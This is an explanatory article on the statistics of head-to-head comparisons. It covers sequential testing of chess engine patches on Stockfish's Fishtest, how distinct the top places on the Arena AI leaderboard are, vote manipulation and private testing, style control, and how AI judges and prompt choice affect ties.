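Fishtest uses a generalized version of the SPRT. Each hypothesis specifies only the normalized Elo, but the calculation needs probabilities for all five pair outcomes. For each hypothesis, the software uses the probabilities consistent with it that best fit the results, so the tester doesn't have to guess the draw rate in advance.

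### How much a sequential test saves

With bounds 2 normalized Elo points apart and false positive and false negative rates of 5% each, a fixed-size test would need about 327,000 games. The sequential test needs about 160,000 on average if the true gain equals one of the bounds. Its average is highest, at about 262,000 games, when the true gain is exactly halfway between them. Any single test can run longer.

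Savings of this size are typical. In *SPRTs*, the documentation of a statistics package, Steinhilber (2023) cites sample-size reductions of 50% or more compared with fixed-sample tests. Bhattacharya (2018) describes a modified sequential test that, at the stricter 0.5% significance level, needs on average about as much data as a fixed-sample test at 5%.

The distance between the bounds matters more than anything else. The average number of games is about 640,000 divided by the square of that distance, if the true gain equals one of the bounds. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* suggests bounds for engines of different strengths:

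| Bounds | Suggested for | Average games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | most engines | 6,400 |
| 0 and 5 | top 200 engines | 26,000 |
| 0 and 3 | top 30 engines | 71,000 |
| 0 and 2 | Stockfish, fast games | 160,000 |

The last column treats the bounds as normalized Elo. A few thousand games can be enough to detect large improvements in a weak engine. Stockfish needs 25 times as many because the improvements left to find are so small.

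Since Fishtest sets its bounds in normalized Elo, the expected length of a test depends only on the bounds, not on the draw rate or the opening book. With a better book, the same patch gains more normalized Elo, so more real improvements pass.

### What the error rates leave out

Stockfish's two-stage procedure accepts a worthless patch only about once in 1,700 attempts. Such a patch passes the first stage 5% of the time and the second, where the lower bound is 0.5, about 1.2% of the time.

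Developers can still weaken this protection by trying many versions of the same idea. Five independent tries at a worthless idea raise the chance that at least one passes the first stage to 23%, and the chance that at least one passes both to 0.3%. The project's guidelines limit developers to four or five tries. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* also tells developers never to stop a standard test themselves unless they find a critical bug early.

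An SPRT is a good way to decide whether a change helps, but a test that passes tends to overestimate the gain because it stops when the results look good. According to the project's FAQ, the estimates are unbiased only if failed patches are included too. Adding up the estimated gains of all accepted patches therefore gives a larger total than a direct match between the old and new versions, so the project measures its progress with separate matches of fixed length.

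### Normalized Elo or game-pair Elo?

In September 2024 vondele opened issue 2134 on Fishtest's development site. It proposed adding a different measure, normalized game pair Elo, to the site's statistics, and possibly replacing normalized Elo with it. The formula uses only the pairs with a winner:

$$100 \times \log_{10} \frac{2 \times WW + WD}{2 \times LL + LD}$$

WW is the number of pairs in which the engine won both games, WD the number with a win and a draw, and so on. A 2–0 pair counts twice. The method is close to dropping ties, but it uses pairs instead of single games. The factor of 100 makes the result match ordinary Elo for engines of similar strength playing from openings with a one-pawn edge.

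Naphthalin, who designed the measure, argued that it hardly depends on the opening book and that its gaps between top engines add up, unlike those in ordinary Elo. He also criticised normalized Elo for making wrong assumptions about how draws are distributed. Van den Bergh replied that normalized Elo, which measures how many games a test needs, makes no assumptions about draws or anything else. He asked whether anyone could prove that the new measure didn't depend on the book, and whether there was a write-up.

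vondele thought the advantage of the new measure was that it used game pairs. Van den Bergh pointed out that normalized Elo uses them too, and vondele's last comment was "ah. So now I don't understand." The discussion stopped there.

The Stockfish project played version 17 against version 14 using two opening books, one unbalanced and one with ordinary three-move openings. The table gives Stockfish 17's lead with each book. The normalized figures are calculated from the published pair counts.

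| Time per game | Book | Elo | Normalized Elo | Game-pair Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds each | unbalanced | 164 | 494 | 221 |
| | ordinary | 72 | 178 | 205 |
| 60 against 240 seconds | unbalanced | 88 | 198 | 98 |
| | ordinary | 19 | 76 | 100 |
| 10 seconds each | unbalanced | 165 | 390 | 185 |
| | ordinary | 108 | 222 | 155 |
| 10 against 40 seconds | unbalanced | 42 | 81 | 40 |
| | ordinary | 11 | 31 | 23 |

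Normalized Elo changes a great deal between books, as it should, because it is meant to show how many games a test needs. In the first match, the values of 494 and 178 mean that the ordinary book would need almost eight times as many games to detect the same difference. Naphthalin's objection about draws overlooks this purpose. Game-pair Elo is much steadier between books, so it is the better choice for reporting how far apart two engines are.

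The eightfold advantage is probably somewhat too large. The project's FAQ warns against comparing books with matches between a new version and an old one, because developers keep the changes that do well on the current testing book, which favours that book. Instead, it recommends playing two copies of the same version against each other, giving one 30% more time, for about 60,000 games on each book. Tests of this kind still found unbalanced books clearly better.

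Game-pair Elo has limits too. It depends little on the opening book in the slower games, but at 10 seconds the results from the two books differ by 17 to 30 points. How much the book matters also depends on the shape of the error curve. In the one-pawn model, the same two engines are 42 game-pair points apart from even positions and 28 apart from openings with a one-pawn edge. Naphthalin designed the measure for engines that would draw more than about 80% of their games from balanced openings. He says that among players rated around 2,000, a gap of 100 ordinary Elo points is only about 50 game-pair points.

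In one match, which engine was ahead depended on the book. Stockfish 17, with 10 seconds against Stockfish 14's 60, led by 7 points on the unbalanced book and trailed by 5 on the ordinary one. Each result came from over 70,000 games, too many for chance to explain the difference. Game-pair Elo also put Stockfish 17 ahead on the unbalanced book (+7) and behind on the ordinary one (−11).

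## Are the top places on AI leaderboards statistically distinct?

The top places on AI leaderboards are mostly not statistically distinct. In Arena's November 2026 text table, the margins of error overlap for all nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten, and only one pair passes a direct test of the difference. First and tenth place are clearly distinct. But private testing and answer style can move a rating by more than the gaps between neighbours, and extra votes don't correct for that.

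### Scores, ranks and rank spreads

Arena publishes a score with a 95% margin of error for each system, along with its number of votes, a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is the system's position when Arena sorts the table by score. The rank spread is the range of ranks that the margins allow, and LMArena defines its two ends as follows:

- The best rank is one plus the number of systems whose whole margin lies above this system's margin.
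- The worst rank is one plus the number of other systems whose margin reaches higher than the bottom of this one's.

| Rank | System | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
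| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

Arena's table with margins gives each system's maker but not its name. The names here come from matching prices and scores with Arena's overview of 22 November, which has no margins. The overview also includes two systems missing from the other table, Gemini 4 Neon in third place and Claude Fable 5.2 in eighth.

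Claude Fable 5, for example, has a margin that runs from 1,500 to 1,508. Only the two leading Gemini systems have margins entirely above 1,508, so Claude Fable 5's best rank is 3. Its worst rank is 10, because the other nine systems in the top ten all have margins that extend above 1,500, while the eleventh-place system's margin ends at 1,499.

Arena used to publish only the best rank in each system's spread, which made systems with few votes look better. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3,995 votes and a score of 1,485 ± 10. Its raw rank is 24 and its spread is 9–50, so the old rule would have listed it as ninth.

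### How Arena calculates the margins

Arena-Rank, the open-source package behind the leaderboards, weights the votes so that systems with fewer comparisons are treated fairly. It calculates margins of error with a formula, whereas the older code used the bootstrap, which refits the ratings to many random resamples of the votes. According to LMArena, this and other changes made the calculation more than 30 times faster. In the package's sample output, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124.07 with a variance of 10.85. Its margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or about 6.5 points.

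*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena handles ties. Arena gives a win or a loss a weight of 2, and counts a tie as one win and one loss with a weight of 1 each. This half-win rule gives every vote the same total weight.

Arena's published margins appear to be based on the actual spread of results, ties included, rather than the coin-flip formula. Seven systems with scores between 1,410 and 1,440 have margins of exactly ±10 when ties count. Excluding ties removes 28% of their votes, which should widen the margins by about 18% if Arena uses the coin-flip formula and about 38% if it uses the actual spread. In Arena's table without ties, their margins average ±13.9, which is 39% wider.

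Large numbers of votes narrow the margin of error less than the simplest formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) has 64,350 votes in the table without ties, which gives a margin of ±2.7 by that formula, but Arena publishes ±4. Reweighting probably explains part of the difference, because a fit that relies heavily on some votes gets less information from the rest.

### Overlapping margins are a strict test

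Two systems' ratings can differ significantly even when their margins of error overlap, though many readers assume otherwise. Suppose two ratings have independent errors, each with a standard error of σ. Their 95% margins stay apart only if the gap is larger than 1.96σ + 1.96σ = 3.92σ. But large errors in opposite directions rarely coincide, so the standard error of the difference is only √2 × σ, and a direct test needs a gap of 1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ. Since margins shrink with the square root of the number of votes, waiting for them to separate takes twice as many votes as the direct test.

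Gemini 4 Argon leads Muse Wonder by 11 points, with margins of ±5 and ±6. Their intervals just overlap before rounding. But a direct test of the difference requires a gap of only √(5² + 6²) = 7.8 points, so Argon's lead is statistically significant. No other neighbouring pair in the top ten passes this test.

Testing many pairs makes false positives more likely. If ten systems were exactly equal and had equally wide margins of error, a direct test of the difference between the highest and lowest scores would be significant 63% of the time. Requiring that the two margins not overlap reduces this to about 15%. The Bonferroni correction instead divides the 5% error rate by the number of pairs. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so a gap must be at least 3.26 standard errors of the difference to be significant, rather than 1.96.

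| Rule for calling two systems different | Neighbouring pairs (of 9) | All pairs (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test of the difference | 1 | 27 |
| Direct test, corrected for 45 pairs | 0 | 15 |
| Margins do not overlap | 0 | 16 |
| Rank spreads do not overlap | 0 | 4 |

These counts could shift by a pair or two, because Arena rounds its figures and the direct test here ignores any correlation between the errors of two ratings.

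The last row is the rule LMArena uses to call two systems tied, and it makes it very hard for them to count as distinct. Argon leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 15 points and their margins don't overlap, but they count as tied because both rank spreads include third place. Argon is third only if its true score is at the bottom of its margin, and Opus 5.5 is third only if its true score is at the top of its own. The two scores are unlikely to be at those extremes at the same time.

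The five Anthropic systems in places 4 to 8 are within 6 points of one another, and no test finds a significant difference between any two of them. Collecting enough votes to change this would take a long time. Even two systems with margins of ±3, which Claude Opus 4.6 (High) reached after 84,375 votes, have to be more than 4 points apart for the direct test to find a significant difference.

Leaving out ties doesn't make the top ten any easier to tell apart. The gap between first and tenth place grows from 29 points to 36, but the margins of error grow too. Argon and Muse Wonder are again the only neighbours that pass the direct test, and their margins of error again overlap.

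### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they could remove to change which system ranks first. Testing every small set is impossible, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two systems, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. Refitting confirms each reversal they report, but the method can miss others. In one set of Chatbot Arena votes, removing just two (0.003%) changed the leader.

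The result mostly reflects how close the leaders were. If two systems are a fraction of a point apart, a couple of carefully chosen votes can reverse their order, which the margins of error already show to be uncertain. The ranking would have a real flaw if a gap much wider than those margins could be reversed.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversing and adding votes. The table shows how many changes it took to put a different system first.

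| Data | Votes | Votes removed | Votes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench (fixed prompts) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

MT-Bench is the smallest of the four, yet changing its leader took nearly 3% of the votes. Huang and colleagues found it much more robust than Chatbot Arena and attribute this to its expert judges and carefully written prompts. Changing randomly chosen votes barely affected the overall Chatbot Arena ranking.

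Oyarhoseini and colleagues then set a harder target, in which the lower of two neighbouring systems had to overtake the other by enough that their margins of error no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but for the systems in places 22 and 23 on Chatbot Arena, removing 19 votes was enough.

That number is surprisingly small. The average system in the data had about 1,800 votes, which implies a margin of up to ±16 points. Removing 19 votes would move its rating by less than 10 points. Either these two systems had far fewer votes than average, or the study's margins are narrower than Arena's.

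The same method can also help someone manipulate a leaderboard. It needed about 74 actions on average to push a chosen system into or out of a top group, compared with 92 for an earlier method. Arena's blind voting makes this harder in practice, because an attacker first has to work out which system wrote which answer.

### Private tests and unequal exposure

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million Arena comparisons of 243 systems from 42 providers, made between January 2024 and April 2025. Some of the team work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their systems less often than its commercial rivals.

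"The Leaderboard Illusion" is best known for its finding that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

Picking the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 identical versions and a margin of ±10 points on each, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average. That is more than the 4-point gap between first and second place in the table above. This inflation shrinks as the released system collects new votes, but if the chosen version suits Arena's voters better than the others, that advantage stays.

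The tested version of a model may also differ from the released one. In Arena-Rank's sample output, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick is 57 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a 2026 table, the version Meta released is 171 points behind the same Gemini system. Neither table adjusts for style. They use different votes, so the comparison is rough, but a difference of more than 100 points is too large to be noise.

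Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' systems far more often than others'. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days, Arena's sampling rate for a system from OpenAI or Google reached 34%, ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

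Appearing in more Arena comparisons narrows a system's margin of error, and it also gives the company more examples of what Arena's users ask and prefer. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company with more of this data can therefore climb the leaderboard without making its system better at other tasks.

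Unequal exposure can also affect the ratings directly. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared several rating methods and found that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when every system had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, they warned, a new system could look stronger than it is. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the table with a twentieth as many votes as Claude Opus 4.6 (High). Its wide margin of error reflects the uncertainty from few votes, but not any bias from an unusual mix of opponents.

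Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 systems without announcing it, although its official list of retired systems had only 47. The ratings of the remaining systems depend partly on their results against the retired ones. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested this dependence by deleting the most influential system from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it. The deletion changed the ranks of 28 systems, one of them by ten places, and changed five places in the top ten. Some of this movement is noise, since many of the systems were already too close to rank reliably.

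Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score, limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, retire open and commercial systems at equal rates, list every system it removes, and more often show the systems whose ratings are most uncertain.

Arena argues that testing systems privately under codenames helps companies decide what to release and lets users try the newest systems. It promises to publish the score of any system that a company eventually releases, but the selection problem remains because the rejected versions' scores stay private. Arena also points out that over 40% of comparisons include an open system. This is compatible with the critics' figures, since each comparison involves two systems.

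Arena has become more open since then. According to its evaluation policy, it has logged every change to its method since July 2025 and published its ranking code and a fraction of its votes. Outsiders can check the method, but they would need all the votes to reproduce the current leaderboard.

### Better answers or better style?

Even a gap that passes every statistical test may not be a gap in ability. Voters tend to prefer longer answers and those with headings, lists and bold text, so a system can gain votes by changing its formatting. Arena's response is called style control. Arena says that it chose the Bradley–Terry model partly because it is easy to extend with extra features, and Arena's extended version adds them to the rating gap:

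$$\text{effective gap} = (R_A - R_B) + \beta\,(\text{style}_A - \text{style}_B)$$

Here, style stands for measurable features such as length, and β is how many points one unit of each feature is worth to voters. The software estimates β and the ratings from the same votes. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A's longer answers are worth 20 points. A then scores about 53% against B, and the ordinary model gives it a 20-point lead that the extended model removes.

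Comparing the table above with Arena's slightly older table without style control shows how much this matters:

| System | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3rd (1,513) | 7th (1,502) |
| An Anthropic system with about 35,000 votes | 4th (1,508) | 19th (1,489) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from Xiaomi | 11th (1,491) | 31st (1,480) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12th (1,491) | 5th (1,504) |
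| An OpenAI system with about 43,000 votes | 43rd (1,457) | 23rd (1,485) |

Fable 5.1 is 22 points ahead of Fable 5 without style control, far outside the margins of error, but 2 points behind with it. Although voters clearly preferred the newer system's answers, style accounts for the whole lead in the style-controlled model.

Neither table is correct for every purpose. A long answer may be padded, or it may cover something that a shorter one missed, and style control removes the average advantage of length in both cases. It also corrects only for features that software can measure. Formatting that makes answers easier to read is a benefit to a user choosing a chatbot but a distraction to someone comparing the systems' reasoning.

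Arena uses the same technique for other biases. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary one-system chats into comparisons, and it began counting those votes in May. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and systems had an advantage if a system from the same maker had written the earlier replies in the chat. The model now has a term for each bias.

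None of these new votes are ties, because Arena discards comparisons that users skip. Under the half-win rule, votes without ties produce larger gaps between scores, so a system with an unusually high share of these votes could be scored slightly too far from its rivals.

### How do vote rankings compare with tests that have right answers?

Vote rankings and test results can disagree about the top systems. Claude Fable 5.2 is eighth on Arena's November overview, 25 points behind the leader, but it ranked first on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index that month, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The highest-placed OpenAI system is 23rd in Arena's table with margins, but an OpenAI system was second on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

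The 41-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and the highest-ranked OpenAI system is about four times its margin of error, too large for sampling error to explain. The two rankings more likely differ because they measure different things. Arena says its text leaderboard shows which system is best at everyday chat, and many everyday requests are too easy to reveal which system is better at hard problems. Someone choosing a system for difficult technical work should give more weight to tests of that work than to a lead of a few points on Arena.

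## Can AI comparisons be designed to end in fewer ties?

AI comparisons can be designed to end in fewer ties. Hard prompts bring out larger differences between systems, and an AI judge that compares two answers directly picks a winner far more often than one that scores each answer separately. But fewer ties don't always make a better ranking. Hard prompts measure something other than everyday use, and a judge that has to choose between two equally good answers adds noise.

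### Choosing prompts on which systems differ

Easy prompts produce more ties, so a tester can save votes by avoiding them. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) had both systems answer every prompt, measured how much the two answers differed, and put the most different pairs first before anyone voted. Their measure compares the probabilities each system assigned to the words it wrote. It therefore detects differences in how sure the systems were of their words, which is only a rough guide to differences in meaning.

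The method worked well for two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, where the first fifth of the sorted list had about 54% fewer ties than a random fifth. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22%. When the team compared Flan-T5 with Dolly, the same measure gave 1% more ties than random selection. Systems from different families already tie less often, so there are fewer ties to remove. The team also used a looser definition of a tie for systems from the same family, which may explain part of the difference.

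This method needs both answers in advance and picks different prompts for each pair of systems. It suits a company comparing two versions of its own model better than it suits a leaderboard, which needs the same prompts for every system. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) selected prompts by their text alone. GPT-4 Turbo checked 200,000 Arena prompts for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and a need for domain knowledge, for about $500. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six of the seven and drew 500 of the rest for a benchmark called Arena-Hard.

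Their cleanest test used 250 hard prompts and 250 random ones from a separate log of ChatGPT conversations. An AI judge graded the systems' answers to both sets. The margins of error did not overlap for 87% of system pairs with the hard prompts, against 76% with the random ones. The hard prompts also produced a ranking much closer to the one from human votes on Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.92 against 0.46. So choosing hard prompts does not always move a ranking away from users' preferences. But the test compared early-2024 systems of widely different strengths, and the result may not hold for today's closely matched leaders.

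### Wider gaps from fewer votes

Arena took the idea further in November 2025 with an Expert leaderboard. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes how an AI model reads each prompt, without seeing the answers, and tags it as "expert" if it seems to come from someone at the forefront of a field. About 5.5% of prompts get the tag, while about a third meet the older Arena-Hard criteria.

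LMArena compared all prompts, hard prompts and expert prompts using equal numbers of votes, because a small set of votes can produce a wide spread of scores by chance. The gap between first and thirtieth place was 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard ones and 84 on expert ones. LMArena did not report the tie rates, so the wider gaps could come from fewer ties or from better systems winning a larger share of the decisive comparisons.

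If every gap between systems is 1.5 times as wide on expert prompts, a tester needs only 44% as many votes to detect it, so a vote on an expert prompt is worth about 2.25 ordinary votes. But of 100,000 votes, only about 5,500 are on expert prompts, and these are worth about 12,400 ordinary votes. A leaderboard that keeps only the expert votes therefore loses most of its power to separate systems.

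The first Expert leaderboard showed this drawback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 1,501 ± 26 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,484 ± 17. A direct test would need a gap of about 31 points to separate the two models, so the 17-point lead was a statistical tie. Selecting hard prompts reduces the number of votes needed only if the tester can choose which prompts people vote on, and Arena's users write their own.

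### Letting the results pick the next prompt

A tester with a fixed set of questions can also choose each one based on the results so far. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* for tasks that software can score, such as summaries and translations. They first estimated each question's difficulty from the scores of earlier systems. They then gave each system questions near its own level, because in their model a question is most informative when the system's expected score is about 50%. Such a question gives about five times as much information as one with an expected score of 95%.

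After a warm-up, the software stops testing systems whose places are clear and concentrates on neighbouring systems whose order is still uncertain. It stops when it reaches 95% confidence in the order of every neighbouring pair or uses up its budget, and it can report any unresolved pair as a tie.

With 2% of the questions, the method ordered about 87% of system pairs the same way as the full test, compared with about 81% for random questions. Its confident orderings were correct 99% of the time. The savings don't include the work of estimating question difficulties, which takes about 70 later evaluations on the same dataset to make up for. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) applies adaptive sampling to comparisons between language models, but only in a simulation that replays comparisons judges had already made.

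Lee (2026) proves in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that when all types of prompt are about equally informative, no way of distributing votes among them is substantially better than sampling them in their natural proportions. Lee finds that this condition holds for most Arena comparisons. The proof ignores constant factors, so it doesn't exclude a two- or threefold saving, which is the size of the gain from expert prompts. When the differences are concentrated in a few types of prompt, it helps to screen all types briefly and then focus on the most informative ones, as Lee's method does.

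Lee also argues that carefully chosen prompts produce larger margins than Arena's open-ended ones, but the evidence is mixed. Among pairs with many votes, the median winner took 82% of decisive comparisons on Arena and about 79% on MT-Bench, a small set of chosen prompts. Lee attributes the large Arena margins to selection, because lopsided pairs attract more votes.

Even ideal prompts cannot eliminate ties if the judge only marks answers right or wrong. Suppose two equally accurate systems succeed or fail independently. If each is right 90% of the time, they tie on 82% of prompts. Harder prompts reduce ties until each system is right half the time. At that point, both are right on a quarter of prompts and both are wrong on another quarter, so they still tie on half. Making the prompts harder still produces more ties. To bring the tie rate below half, the judge has to grade answers more finely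 than right or wrong.

### Separate scores or a direct comparison

An AI judge can score each answer separately, with equal scores counting as a tie, or it can read both answers and say which is better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested both methods with GPT-5 as the judge. When scoring each answer from 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied in the main benchmark of 5,000 Arena prompts.

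For the direct comparison, Landesberg used 7,000 pairs and let the judge answer "A", "B" or "tie":

| Method, on the same 7,000 pairs | Ties | Correct when it named a winner | Correct overall, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

"Correct" here means agreeing with the reference scores that came with the data. In 3,662 of the pairs, the judge gave both answers the same score when it scored them separately, although one had a higher reference score. When the same judge compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the gap in reference scores was small to 94.1% when it was large. Most of those ties therefore came from the coarse scores, since the judge could often tell which answer was better.

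In the main benchmark, the reference scores were equal for 16% of pairs, so a judge that declares ties in only 4% probably picks a winner in many pairs that are actually tied.

People also agree with one another more when they compare directly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five people judged the look of images by rating each one and by choosing between two. Their agreement was 0.37 for direct choices and 0.31 for choices derived from their ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

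Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three AI judges assess 15,406 answers in several formats. They used GPT-4's scores as the reference. Picking an answer at random would match GPT-4's favourite 36% of the time. Each range spans the results of the three judges.

| Format | Two random answers score the same | Prompts with a tie for best answer | Best answer matches GPT-4's |
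|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Direct comparisons, five possible verdicts | 4–7% | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The format explains 97% of the variation in the first column of figures, and the choice of judge explains less than 1%. A finer scale helps less than it seems to, because the judges used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores, mostly multiples of five.

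The direct comparisons had the fewest ties but matched GPT-4 less often than the 0–100 scores did. The most likely reason is that each judge saw each pair in only one order and favoured one position. The reference may also favour scoring formats because it consists of scores.

*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) gives an example in which avoiding ties harmed a ranking more than the ties did. Nine programs estimated how likely each online comment was to be toxic, and the program closer to the right answer won the comparison. The resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.23 with accuracy. Programs that always answered 0 or 1 won too often, because they beat more cautious programs whenever both were right. Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 turned 88% of the comparisons into ties and raised the correlation to 0.93. On a second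 dataset, however, rounding lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.69.

Direct comparison also takes more calls to the judge. Scoring four answers separately takes four calls, while comparing every pair takes six. For 20 answers, the numbers are 20 and 190. When Landesberg limited the amount of text the judge could process, direct comparison was worse than separate scoring at picking the best of four answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also cites evidence that direct comparisons make both people and AI judges more likely to favour length and tone.

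A judge can also compare two answers one aspect at a time. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) used a panel of AI judges, each of which looked at one aspect, such as logic or domain knowledge, and could answer "no preference". The answer with more votes won, so the panel tied only if the votes were level. In 14 of 15 tests, this was the best of four methods for picking one answer out of eight. Guan and Du kept the "no preference" option because forcing a choice between two equally good or equally bad answers would add noise.

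### When a forced choice is only noise

A judge may be able to give a reason for preferring one answer and still be guessing. Take the earlier example of 220 wins, 180 losses and 600 ties, and suppose the judge has to pick a winner in the ties as well:

- If the judge guesses, A's lead falls from 2.0 standard errors to about 1.3, just as it does when an analyst tosses a coin for each tie.
- If the picks favour A by 55% to 45%, like the decisive comparisons, its lead rises to 3.2.
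- The break-even split is about 52% to 48%.

Forcing a judge to pick a winner helps even if the judge is only slightly better than chance on close calls, as long as its errors don't favour one system. A tester can check whether the judge is guessing in several ways.

The simplest check is to give the judge the same answer twice. Gondara and colleagues did this about 4,000 times per judge. DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen correctly called a tie in 95.8% and 99.6% of cases. Nvidia's Nemotron did so in only 42.3% and otherwise mostly favoured the first answer, so its verdicts on close pairs would be unreliable.

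Another check is to ask people to repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two answers on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and ten of them repeated some of their choices three days later. They favoured the same answer again in 73.9% of cases after a "much better" verdict and in 58.6% after a "slightly better" one. The difference could be chance, since there were only 75 comparisons. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger dataset, where other people were 3.65 percentage points more likely to agree with a strong preference than with a weak one.

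A graded scale lets voters record these weak preferences without counting them as full wins or ties. Gondara and colleagues, for example, converted a strong preference into a win probability of 88%, a slight one into 73% and a tie into 50%.

Comparing an AI judge's scores with human choices can show which score gaps are too small to be reliable. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems redraw scientific figures as editable slides, and uses an AI judge to score each attempt. When two attempts scored less than two points apart, the judge's preference matched the human choice about half the time, which is no better than chance. When they scored more than ten points apart, it matched 87% of the time. The benchmark therefore counts gaps below two points as ties, which adds ties but removes the unreliable verdicts.

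### Asking the judge in both orders

The position bias of AI judges varies by judge and by question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer in most trials on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 17, which is close to an even split. Yet each judge had a significant position bias on 24 of the 29 questions. A judge can lean towards the first answer on some questions and the second on others, so a balanced average doesn't make its individual verdicts reliable.

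*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common rule of recording a tie when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the two answers. This rule can add many ties. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, the judges kept their verdict after the answers were swapped in only 64.8% of comparisons on average, so the rule would turn up to about 35% of comparisons into ties.

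Those extra ties replace verdicts whose accuracy was close to chance. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. A judge's first verdict was right 60–69% of the time when it stayed the same after the answers were swapped, and 47–51% of the time when it flipped. The study also predicted flips from the judge's internal activity during the first comparison, which could make some of the second calls unnecessary.

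How to handle a disagreement depends on the purpose of the comparison. Guan and Du pick a winner at random because a knockout tournament needs one. On a leaderboard, counting the disagreement as half a win for each side gives the same average result as a random pick, with less noise.

Graded verdicts can find a winner in some of these ties. In Gondara and colleagues' model, a verdict is scored in favour of the answer shown first, and the score is the sum of the judge's real preference for that answer and its position bias. Suppose the judge calls A "much better" (+2) when A comes first and B "slightly better" (+1) when B comes first. The common rule records a tie because the winner changed with the order. But the judge favoured A more strongly when A came first than it favoured B when B came first. Half the difference, (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, is its preference for A, and the remaining 1.5 of the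 +2 verdict is position bias.

Scoring answers separately doesn't fully avoid the problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), AI judges scored answers against written criteria, and balancing the order of what they read changed the top answer on 15–41% of prompts.

### More answers and reworded prompts

A system can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the result of comparing a single pair of answers may reflect luck. If a judge compares three pairs per prompt and the tester adds up the results, ties become rarer. With the win, tie and loss rates from the earlier example, the tie rate per prompt falls from 60% to 36% if the three results are independent.

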